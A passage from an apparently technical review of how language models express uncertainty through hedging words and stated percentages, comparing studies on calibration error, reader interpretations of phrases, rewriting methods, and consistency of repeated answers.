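The accuracy of "probably" falls by 18 points, even though the model follows the same rule throughout and its estimates of its chance of being right are always correct. So the 0.76 correlation doesn't prove that the models in the study misused their phrases. Narrower phrases or percentages could reduce the drift, but a few everyday words can't cover the whole range of probabilities precisely.

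A coarse vocabulary explains changes in the order of the phrases less easily than it explains the drift. If a model uses "almost certainly" only for chances above 90%, those answers should be right more often than the "probably" ones on every dataset. The low ranking correlation is therefore a more serious problem than the drift. However, phrases with nearly the same meaning, such as "likely" and "probably", can change order without misleading anyone, and the models used more than ten phrases on all seven datasets. A fairer test would sort the phrases into three or four clearly different levels and check whether the levels stay in order.

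Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of difficulty within one subject by comparing GSM8K with the harder MATH-500. The rankings of the phrases on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.38 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.26 for Mistral 7B. Liu and colleagues treat these low correlations as evidence that difficulty disrupts the order of the phrases. But the same models averaged only 0.12 and 0.11 across the original seven datasets, so a change of subject may disrupt the order more than a change of difficulty.

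Human experts have similar problems. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) checked 2,662 chest X-ray reports against reports of CT scans taken within 12 hours of the X-rays, because CT scans show more detail. The CT reports confirmed findings that radiologists had called "likely" less often than the word suggested, and "possible" findings more often. The radiologists tended to be underconfident about atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and overconfident about infections. They also differed in which words they preferred and how well they used them.

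These patients may not be typical, since doctors are more likely to order a CT scan soon after an X-ray when something is unclear. The CT reports also contain hedges. But if trained specialists don't use "likely" to mean the same thing for two lung conditions, a language model seems unlikely to do so for law and mathematics.

### What readers take a phrase to mean

Intelligence agencies had trouble with these phrases long before language models did. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, described a 1951 report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He had meant about a 65% chance, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay he proposed fixed meanings, including about 75% for "probable" and about 93% for "almost certain".

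Most researchers now measure how people interpret these phrases instead of prescribing what they should mean. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences in which a named person "believes it is likely" that, for example, her boss has two pets. Participants estimated how probable the speaker thought the statement was, from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. They couldn't know whether the boss had any pets, so their own knowledge was unlikely to affect their answers. Each person rated each of 14 phrases twice, for 188 ratings per phrase. As a group, people put the phrases in a sensible order, but individual ratings varied a good deal.

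The researchers gave the same task to ten language models, and seven interpreted the phrases much as people did. But when the statements could be checked, the models rated the same phrase differently depending on whether the statement was true or false, which people did far less. In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages that both called a claim "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are causing climate change, but mentioned only a "possible link" between vaccines and autism.

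A study that uses a language model to turn hedges into numbers could be seriously distorted if the model's scores depend on whether it judges the answers correct. Suppose every answer contains the word "probably", and the model scores it as 75% when it judges the answer correct and 60% when it doesn't. If those judgments are often right, correct answers will get higher scores than wrong ones, and the hedges will appear to discriminate well even though they are all the same word.

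Newer models interpret probability phrases fairly well when the phrases aren't attached to a statement that may itself seem true or false. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give numbers for 11 phrases and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did but tended to give slightly higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The human average is misleading because some people read "possible" as close to 0% and others as close to 50%.

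Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a random number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked separately what number that phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were off by about 27 points, which is worse than the 25 points they would have been off by if they had answered "50" every time. A model that translates phrases well might still choose them badly when it answers a question, because it also has to judge how likely its answer is to be right.

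### Ratings for whole sentences

Real answers use many more expressions than the 11 or 14 in these studies, and often combine several, as in "I think it was probably 1961". Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, therefore collected ratings for whole sentences. They had four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write answers to 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence. Five people rated each of 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100.

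The researchers then identified workers who had reliably followed the instructions, calculated the average rating those workers gave at each level of confidence, and discarded any rating more than one standard deviation from it. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings remained, and only 1,622 sentences had at least three. Some of the discarded ratings were certainly careless, but others must have come from people who read the sentence differently. The dataset therefore makes readers seem to agree more than they do. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that even "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

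A small language model trained on some of the remaining data predicts how confident a sentence sounds. Its typical error on the 1,622 sentences was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when asked directly (square roots of the published squared errors). Some of that advantage may come from training the small model on ratings that had passed the same filter as the test ratings. The model is still useful because it takes very little compute to run and probably contains too little factual knowledge for its predictions to depend on whether an answer is true.

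They used this tool to score several models' answers to SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4 had a calibration error of 0.54 when asked the questions plainly, and 0.20 when the prompt also told it to hedge if uncertain. GPT-5's error barely changed, from 0.471 to 0.467.

Wang and colleagues argue that an average loses too much information. In a survey of 142 radiologists, 17.6% took "possibly" to mean a 10–25% chance, 16.9% chose 25–75% and 4.9% chose 0–5%. The researchers instead represent each phrase with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how common each interpretation is between 0% and 100%. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape:

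Average interpretation = α / (α + β)

The larger the sum α + β, the more closely readers agree. For example, α = 7 and β = 3 give an average of 70% with a standard deviation of about 14 points. With α = 70 and β = 30 the average is still 70%, but the standard deviation is under 5 points.

### Checking "probably" against its record

Suppose readers, on average, take "probably" to mean a 70% chance of being right. A model uses the word in 200 of its 1,000 answers, and 110 of those 200 (55%) are right. Readers therefore overestimate the accuracy of these answers by 15 percentage points. These answers make up a fifth of the total, so they add 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 to the model's expected calibration error.

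With 200 answers, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the true accuracy is very unlikely to be 70%. If the model had used "probably" only 20 times and been right 11 times, the margin would be about 22 points, which is too wide to tell whether the word was misleading.

The average interpretation can also understate how wrong readers are. If half of readers take "probably" to mean 50% and the other half 90%, the average is 70%. That average is off by 15 points, but some readers are off by 5 points and others by 35, so readers are off by 20 points on average.

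Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, made this kind of comparison with real data. They took readers' interpretations of 115 phrases from psychology studies, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then looked for the set of numbers that best predicted which of a model's answers were right. If an answer contained several phrases, they averaged the numbers. For GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science questions, some of the results were:

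| Phrase | Readers | Best fit to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Absolutely certain" | 92% | 100% |
| "Almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "Very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |
| "Likely" | 66% | 0% |

According to these figures, "I think" is a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely", which few readers would guess. But the fitted numbers are hard to take literally, because they imply that all of GPT-4o's "likely" answers were wrong, even though it gets about 70% of SciQ questions right in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Perhaps it used the word only a few times, or the researchers rescaled the results to run from 0 to 100%. The table is stronger evidence that the phrases rank in an unexpected order than that "very likely" answers are right 36% of the time.

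The difference in order also affects discrimination. On the mathematics questions in GSM8K, readers' numbers gave GPT-4o's phrases an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than chance, because phrases that sound confident to people were more common on its wrong answers. The fitted numbers raised the AUROC to about 0.6. On SciQ, numbers fitted to one model's answers also worked moderately well for others, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72. But using fitted numbers requires a set of graded answers, and each phrase has to be translated, so the numbers don't help someone who just reads "very likely" in a chat window.

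### Changing the words

Researchers can change a model's phrases instead of telling readers what they mean. In the example above, replacing "probably" with "slightly more likely than not" would close the gap, assuming that readers take the new phrase to mean about 55%. But the model would still get 90 answers wrong, and readers would be no better at telling them from the 110 right ones.

For every pair of phrases, Wang and colleagues calculate how much the overall calibration error would change if one replaced the other. They then choose the replacements that reduce the error most without changing the mix of phrases too much. Their advice to radiologists, which included writing "may" instead of "likely" for oedema (fluid in the lungs), reduced the error on reports set aside for testing. They warn against taking this too far, since replacing every "present" with "maybe" would make the reports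 much less useful.

They also tried the method on language models, which had to choose one of 12 phrases to describe their confidence in each answer. The calibration errors were:

| | SciQ, before | SciQ, after | TruthfulQA, before | TruthfulQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

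The replacements removed more than half of the error where it was large and made almost no difference where it was already small. However, the probabilities for the 12 phrases came from GPT-4o. With probabilities from a survey of 123 people instead, the errors before correction were higher. On TruthfulQA, for example, GPT-4o's error was 0.37 with the survey's probabilities and 0.26 with its own, using a version of the measure that accounts for the whole distribution. The replacements may therefore fit the probabilities GPT-4o gives the phrases better than those a human reader would give them.

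Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to choose better hedging words. They sampled ten answers to each question from the model, measured how much the answers agreed, and trained it on sentences with a matching level of confidence. On a set of questions from Google searches, its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28 and its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, the calibration error fell only from 0.78 to 0.76, although the training questions came from that dataset. Abstentions count as zero confidence in the AUROC, so part of the improvement could come from better decisions about when to abstain rather than better hedging.

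*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* rewrites whole answers, in four steps:

1. Estimate how likely the answer is to be right, from its wording, from the probabilities the model gave to the words, or from how often the model repeats the answer in 20 attempts.
2. Correct this estimate using graded answers. If answers with an estimate of 80% are right only 60% of the time, 80% becomes 60%.
3. Look up the five hedges whose Beta distributions are closest to the corrected estimate.
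4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with those hedges as a guide, without changing its meaning.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) also chooses hedges to match a given confidence level, based on how people, on average, interpret 35 expressions.

The researchers tested the rewriting method on five models that anyone can download. These are the average calibration errors when they used repeated answers for the first step, which worked best overall:

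| | Original answers | Model told to hedge | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Rewriting removed between 45% and 59% of the error, while telling the models to hedge removed very little. Substantial error remained, particularly on TruthfulQA, where it was about 0.24 or more for three of the five models.

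The hedging in the rewritten answers was only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers estimated confidence from repeated answers, the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.64 on MMLU, from 0.50 to 0.59 on SQuAD 2.0 and from 0.61 to 0.66 on TruthfulQA. When they used only the original wording, the AUROC hardly changed on any dataset. This is expected, because lowering every estimate by a fixed rule doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. Improving the ranking requires new information about each answer, such as whether the model repeats it.

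A correction based on one dataset also reduced the error on the other two, by 30–62% with repeated answers. The models were overconfident on all three datasets, so making their answers sound less sure was bound to help to some extent. The result therefore need not contradict the finding by Liu and colleagues that a phrase's record carries over poorly. The same correction could increase the error on questions where a model was already too cautious.

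The most important limitation is that no people judged the rewritten answers. Three small language models rated how confident the answers sounded, and the same models had supplied the numbers for the list of hedges. If they wrongly rated "presumably" at 55%, the method would put it in answers with a 55% chance of being right, and their later ratings would not reveal the error. Their ratings correlate at about 0.85 with the human ratings collected by Tao and colleagues, but that figure covers only the ratings that passed the filter. Two of the three raters are versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 8B, the families that did worst when Petridis and colleagues tested models on turning numbers into phrases and back. The researchers gave the raters examples of human ratings to follow, which should help. A direct test would show people the rewritten answers, ask how likely each one is to be right, and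 compare their estimates with the grades.

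## Hedges compared with stated percentages and repeated answers

Economists compared their newspaper index with the VIX because both should rise when people are uncertain. Researchers can likewise compare a model's hedges with the percentage it gives when asked how sure it is, and with how often it gives the same answer when asked again. Agreement among the three does not establish that the hedges track the model's errors, because all three can be wrong in the same way. If a misconception is common in the training text, for example, a model may state it without hedging, give 95% confidence and repeat it every time.

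Unlike the economists, researchers can find out whether hedges mark errors by grading the answers. They need a second signal, such as stated percentages or repeated answers, to find out why hedges fail. A model may have no information about which of its answers are wrong, or it may have some that its wording doesn't reflect.

### Asking for a percentage

The simplest method is to ask for an answer and a confidence in the same prompt, though some researchers ask for the confidence afterwards in a separate request. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a prompt that limits the reply to a whole number from 0 to 100 and defines 0 as almost no chance of being right, 70 as moderately confident and 100 as totally certain. Software then reads the number and divides it by 100.

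The earliest work, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage. The researchers sorted arithmetic problems into types and measured how often GPT-3 got each type right. They then trained it on about 10,000 of its own answers, each labelled with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. If GPT-3 got 30% of a type right, every answer of that type was labelled "30%", including the correct ones.

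The training problems were all addition and subtraction, and the test problems were of other kinds. On questions with several correct answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.4 percentage points, compared with 31.1 for a constant percentage chosen from the training data. On multiplication and division, the constant had the smaller gap, 8.5 points against 19.0. GPT-3 happened to be about as accurate on those problems as on the training ones, so the constant looked well calibrated even though it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

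Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that chat models such as GPT-4 could give useful percentages without special training. They also had the models choose from a list of phrases running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", which makes their study an unusually direct comparison of words and numbers. These are GPT-4's calibration errors:

| | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
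|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a percentage | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Four answers with percentages, keeping the likeliest | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| A phrase, converted using a survey of readers | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| A phrase, converted using its accuracy on other questions | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

(Their definition of ECE mentions squared gaps, so it is safest to compare these figures only with each other.)

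The phrases in the last row have an advantage because they were adjusted using graded answers. When Tian and colleagues also used graded answers to adjust the single percentages, the error fell to 0.08 on SciQ and 0.16 on TruthfulQA, which removes most of the phrases' lead. Asking for four answers also helped on those two datasets, perhaps because a model is less likely to state 95% after listing three alternatives.

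*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. The five models tested mostly gave percentages between 80% and 100%, but their accuracy was much lower. In one of several remedies the researchers tried, the model rates each step of its reasoning and the researchers multiply the ratings. Five steps at 95% give 77%, so this lowers confidence whether or not the model has identified a mistake. The right prompt could reduce the ECE considerably, but the percentages remained poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

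### Percentages from newer models

Newer models tend to be better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the ECE fell from 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.096 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-5 scored 0.067 at its standard setting. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also a recent model, had an ECE of 0.344. A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models.

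The study also gives Brier scores, which help to show whether a model with a low ECE also states higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model with accuracy p that always stated p would score p × (1 − p). Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76.0% of the time, so it would have scored 0.182 by always stating 76%. Its actual score was much better, at 0.103. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 57.8% of the time and scored 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.244 it would have got by always stating 57.8%.

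Some recent models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions as agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was correct about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

The gap was far larger on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its stated chance of resolving each one averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). It did tend to give higher chances to the conjectures it went on to resolve (AUROC 0.714), though with so few successes the margin of error on the AUROC is about 0.2. A mathematician could still use the percentages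 to rank the conjectures and start with the highest, without relying on the values themselves.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models judge texts, their verdicts are more consistent with their stated confidence than those of older models. This makes the percentages easier to use, but a verdict can be consistent with its percentage even when both are wrong.

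### Failures that hedges share

Models' use of hedges is also overconfident, mostly because they leave hedges out. Sadi and colleagues found that three-quarters of the wrong answers in their study had no hedge.

Percentages also cluster at round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the probabilities that Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B assigned to the numbers they might write. On a scale from 0 to 100, where about a fifth of the numbers are multiples of five, those multiples received 92% and 94% of the probability on the most likely numbers. On a scale from 0 to 20, where about a quarter are multiples of five, they received 67% and 70%. The training text may be responsible, since Ulmer and colleagues found that 100 is especially common among percentages in news articles, and 50 in books and Reddit comments.

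Rounding 87% to 85% does little harm. Giving nearly every answer the same number is a bigger problem, as when GPT-5.6-sol put almost all its answers between 90% and 100%. Hedges are usually worse, because most answers have none and so cannot be ranked by confidence.

Hedges and stated percentages both depend on the prompt. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different role-playing situations. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty only in words, only in numbers or not at all. When playing a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms. The calibration of the hedges and the percentages varied greatly between situations. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which prompting for probabilities across several candidate answers improved calibration on several datasets but made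 it worse for Qwen3-4B on olympiad mathematics.

The last shared failure is a low ECE without good discrimination, which can also occur when hedges are converted into numbers. In experiments by Tian and colleagues, converting GPT-3.5's phrases into numbers based on their accuracy gave an ECE of 0.06 on SciQ, compared with 0.23 for its stated percentages. However, the phrases were slightly worse for deciding which answers to keep. As the researchers discarded the least confident answers, average accuracy among the rest was 0.67 using the phrases and 0.74 using the percentages.

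### Asking the same question again

A percentage is still something the model writes about itself. Repeated answers avoid self-reports altogether. If a model gives 1961 every time, researchers say its intrinsic confidence in 1961 is high, and if it alternates between 1961 and 1962, they say it is low. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured it in four steps:

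1. Ask the question and extract the claim from the answer. "It was probably 1961" becomes "it was 1961".
2. Ask the same question 20 more times, with the usual randomness in how the model chooses words.
3. Have another language model check whether each new answer contradicts the claim. "Hawaii" doesn't contradict "Honolulu", so an answer that is merely less specific does no harm.
4. Calculate the score:

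Intrinsic confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / repeated answers)

Suppose 13 of the 20 answers are 1961, five are 1962 and two are refusals. Yona and colleagues count refusals as not contradicting the claim, so the intrinsic confidence is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each repeated answer by whether it supports the claim, and counts an unclear verdict as half. If the checker marks the refusals as unclear, the score is 0.70. If it marks them as not supporting 1961, the score is 0.65.

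The next step is to measure the wording. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim after seeing only how the model phrased it. A plain statement scores about 1, and "probably" about 0.7. Faithful calibration is agreement between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, and the score for one answer is:

Faithfulness = 1 − average gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence

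The average covers all the claims in the answer. If the intrinsic confidence is 0.75, "It was probably 1961" has a gap of 0.05 and a faithfulness of 0.95. "It was 1961" has a gap of 0.25 and a faithfulness of 0.75. The calculation doesn't use the grade, so neither score would change if the correct year were 1958.

A language model usually estimates the decisiveness, which adds another source of error. When Liu, Yona and colleagues tried the original scoring method on 300 short answers, its ratings correlated only 0.21 with human ratings of the same hedges, compared with 0.67 for their own method.

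### How constant hedging can raise the score

Models repeat many of their answers consistently, so a plain average of faithfulness would favour a model that never hedged. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten levels of intrinsic confidence and give each level equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, which they treat as the baseline.

They tested five GPT and Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models produced no hedges and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra. Liu, Yona and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 when the prompt didn't ask for uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple requests for each dataset.

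The proposed remedy, MetaFaith, tells the model that it is very aware of its own uncertainty and gives it examples of hedging language. On a set of questions about films, books and people, this raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Without the description of self-awareness, the score was 0.68 or 0.69. Human judges preferred MetaFaith answers to those from a simpler prompt in 83% of comparisons.

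These gains are less convincing than they look, because a model can beat 0.5 without matching its hedges to its confidence. Suppose its answers cover all ten levels and it uses the same wording for every one:

| Wording of every answer | Decisiveness | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| "Probably" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| "There is an even chance that" | 0.5 | 0.75 |

In the last row, the gap is zero for answers with an intrinsic confidence of 0.5 and rises to 0.5 at either extreme, so it averages 0.25. A model could therefore raise its score from 0.57 to 0.75 just by sounding doubtful about everything, and only a score above 0.75 would rule this out. The correlation between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence is a better test, and Yona and colleagues found it weak even for two of their best combinations of model and prompt.

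Liu, Yona and colleagues also report that two methods designed to align confidence with accuracy made the wording much less faithful. One of them cut GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.13. If the answers covered all ten levels, the score should not fall below 0.25, even with the worst choice of wording for each level. Some levels were probably empty, which makes the two scores hard to compare.

Their evidence that faithfulness and accuracy are separate problems is sounder. Across datasets and prompts, the correlation between the faithfulness score and the ECE of intrinsic confidence was between -0.25 and 0.25 for nine of the 16 models. For one model it reached 0.58, so that model's wording tended to be more faithful where its intrinsic confidence was a worse guide to accuracy.

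### What a phrase means to the model that uses it

A model might use "perhaps" for answers it gives every time it is asked the same question. Readers would misunderstand the word, but it would still be informative to anyone who knew the model's habits. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, by Gabrielle Liu and Arman Cohan, tests this possibility with 11 datasets and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt told the models to hedge.

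For each phrase, Liu and Cohan averaged the intrinsic confidence of the sentences that contained it. They call this average the marker internal confidence. If "probably" appears in three sentences with intrinsic confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its marker internal confidence is 0.7.

The values were fairly stable within a dataset. When the researchers used them to predict the intrinsic confidence of new sentences from the same dataset, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 across models. On a different dataset, the error was higher for every model, ranging from 0.12 to 0.29. For Qwen3-32B, "probably" averaged 0.58 on SimpleQA's difficult factual questions and 0.96 on SciQ's science questions. "Possibly" averaged 0.86 on SciQ, so the model was more consistent when it wrote "possibly" on SciQ than when it wrote "probably" on SimpleQA.

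Within a dataset, different phrases had rather similar values. Their spread (standard deviation divided by average) ranged from 0.08 for two recent Gemini models to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's text gives a range of 0.17 to 0.29, which leaves out those two models and GPT-5. For 12 of the 13 models, a phrase's value varied more between datasets than the values of different phrases varied within one.

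If a model gives the same answer nearly every time, all its phrases will have values close to 1, so a small spread isn't always caused by the wording. Liu and Cohan reply that intrinsic confidence generally ran from 0 to 1 on each task, but a few very inconsistent answers would be enough to produce that range.

With a prompt adapted from *MetaFaith*, the spread fell in all four models tested, for example from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt may therefore make models hedge more without choosing their phrases more carefully, which would fit the weakness in the faithfulness score.

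The most encouraging result was that models seemed to keep their phrases in a consistent order. The correlation between rankings on different datasets was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. But Liu and Cohan had counted "no hedge" as a phrase, and much of the consistency depended on it:

| | Counting "no hedge" as a phrase | Actual hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
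| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The median for all 13 models fell from 0.77 to 0.39. A small example shows how one item can have so much influence. Suppose plain statements rank first on two datasets, and the hedges follow in the order "likely", "probably", "possibly" on one and in reverse on the other. The rankings of the three hedges alone have a correlation of −1, but including plain statements raises the correlation to +0.2.

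Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B kept their phrases in order without this help. For most of the other models, the difference between hedged and unhedged answers was much more reliable than the differences between individual hedges. This supports simply comparing hedged with unhedged answers, and calls for caution with finer scales.

### Whether faithful hedges are enough

Yona and colleagues argue that researchers should compare a model's wording with its intrinsic confidence instead of with the truth. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

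1. Intrinsic confidence is always available to the model, at least in principle.
2. The model may be unable to tell which of its answers are correct, especially when a warning matters most.
3. If it can't tell, the only way for it to be calibrated is to hedge every answer equally, which makes the hedges useless.
4. If it is firmly committed to a false claim, hedging that claim misrepresents its internal state.
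5. Therefore its wording should match its intrinsic confidence.

The claim that intrinsic confidence is available to a model as it chooses its words is plausible but unproven. Researchers need 20 more answers to estimate that confidence, and a model writing a single answer doesn't have them. The weak correlations suggest that the model often doesn't draw on the same information.

The point about equal hedging holds only if the model has no information about which answers are wrong. ChatGPT's forecasts for the 87 conjectures were far too high, but they still carried some information, so calibrated percentages could have differed from one conjecture to another. Equal hedging can still discourage a reader from accepting every answer, though it can't help the reader choose which ones to check.

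Hedging a firmly held claim can also be honest. A person who says, "I'm sure it was 1961, but I'm often wrong about dates," reports both their conviction and their record. A model could do the same if its training included information about its past errors.

Even if every step were sound, faithful hedges would be enough for a reader only if intrinsic confidence showed how likely an answer was to be wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 addition questions and gets 90 right, then answers 100 multiplication questions and gets 30 right. It gives each answer every time, including the wrong ones, so its intrinsic confidence is always 1. Here are two ways it could word the answers, with faithfulness as a plain average:

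| | Faithfulness | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements throughout | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| "90% sure" for addition, "30% sure" for multiplication | 0.60 | 0 | 0.81 |

The plain statements are perfectly faithful, but 80 of the 200 are wrong, and the reader gets no warning about those 80. The faithfulness score doesn't reflect these errors because the model repeats its wrong answers as consistently as its correct ones.

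GPT-4's results in *Just Ask for Calibration* suggest that this happens in practice. Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed as a measure of confidence. This measure had a calibration error of 0.08 on ordinary trivia but 0.45 on TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions. When they used it to decide which TruthfulQA answers to keep, average accuracy was 0.46, compared with 0.65 for GPT-4's own phrases. Wording that matched the repeated answers would probably have been a worse guide there than the phrases GPT-4 chose. On ordinary trivia, repeated answers did slightly better than phrases (0.95 against 0.93), so they are a poor guide mainly where the model has learned something false.

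The second row of the table shows the reverse case, in which the wording tracks errors well but is unrelated to how consistently the model repeats each answer. The labels that Lin and colleagues used to train GPT-3 had this property. They acknowledge that a correct answer such as "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence label because GPT-3 usually failed at multiplying two-digit numbers. These labels would still help a reader decide which answers to check much more than faithful plain statements would.

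In the study by Liu and Cohan, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, although its intrinsic confidence in that claim was 1.00. The faithfulness score penalises this hedge whether or not the claim is true. If Vujović was born elsewhere, the score penalises a warning that readers needed.

### Finding the fault

Only the comparison with grades shows whether hedges warn readers of errors. If they don't, researchers can calculate the AUROC of percentages and repeated answers for the same claims and use the results to narrow down the cause. Tian and colleagues came close to this by testing phrases, percentages and repeated answers on the same questions, although their models had to choose a phrase from a list. No published study appears to have made the full comparison with hedges that models produced unasked. The results could point to these faults:

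| Hedges | Percentages | Repeated answers | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Informative | Informative | The model can report its doubt but leaves it out of its ordinary wording |
| Uninformative | Uninformative | Informative | The model is less consistent when it is wrong, but neither kind of self-report reflects this |
| Uninformative | Uninformative | Uninformative | The model makes its mistakes consistently |

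A signal is "informative" if it separates right answers from wrong ones clearly better than chance. A prompt that asks for hedges might fix the first fault. Researchers could address the second by training the model to match its wording to its repeated answers, as Tao and colleagues did with Qwen3 8B. Neither remedy would help much with the third, because faithful wording would only make the model state its mistakes plainly.

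Repeated answers can also be informative when a model's wording is unfaithful in only one direction. Readers will waste effort on checking if the model hedges many answers that it gives every time, and they will miss errors if it states inconsistent answers plainly. The average gap between wording and consistency counts both faults the same way, so it helps to report them separately.

Even when all three signals are uninformative, the model may still contain information about whether its answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which stated confidence was close to chance, but simple programs that read the model's internal activity separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8. A reader with only a chat window has neither the graded answers needed to train such programs nor the access to the model's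 internals needed to run them.

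## What changes hedging besides the risk of error

Baker and colleagues compared left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers to check that their index was not just measuring partisanship. A model's hedging could also be biased, for example if a chatbot hedges more when a user sounds sad or writes in Japanese. Its hedges would then partly reflect the user's mood or language, making them a worse guide to which answers are wrong.

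### Holding the answer fixed

To test for slant, researchers can ask a model the same questions under two conditions that differ in one respect, such as the user's stated job. They grade the answers, keep the questions the model got right both times, and calculate:

Shift = share of answers hedged in condition A − share hedged in condition B

They then repeat the calculation for the questions the model got wrong both times. If either shift clearly differs from zero, something other than correctness is affecting the hedges.

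Grading one answer per question isn't quite enough, because a right answer can be a lucky guess. Many probably were when Sadi and colleagues removed a key detail from their questions. It is safer to ask each question perhaps 20 times in each condition and compare only the questions on which the model's error rate stays about the same across conditions.

This precaution matters even for small changes in tone. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), models were more accurate with neutral or very polite prompts than with very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, though the difference was usually small. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) found that tone also changes the length of answers, and longer answers have more room for hedges.

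No published study appears to have run the full test on unelicited hedges, but several come close.

### Prompt wording and tone

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high school student's experiment, put 50 factual questions and 50 questions of opinion to three small models. Each question appeared alone, with an invitation to add caveats, or with a demand for a straight answer and "no maybes". GPT-4o-mini then scored the hedging in all 900 responses from 0 to 4:

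| | Caveats invited | Question alone | Straight answer demanded |
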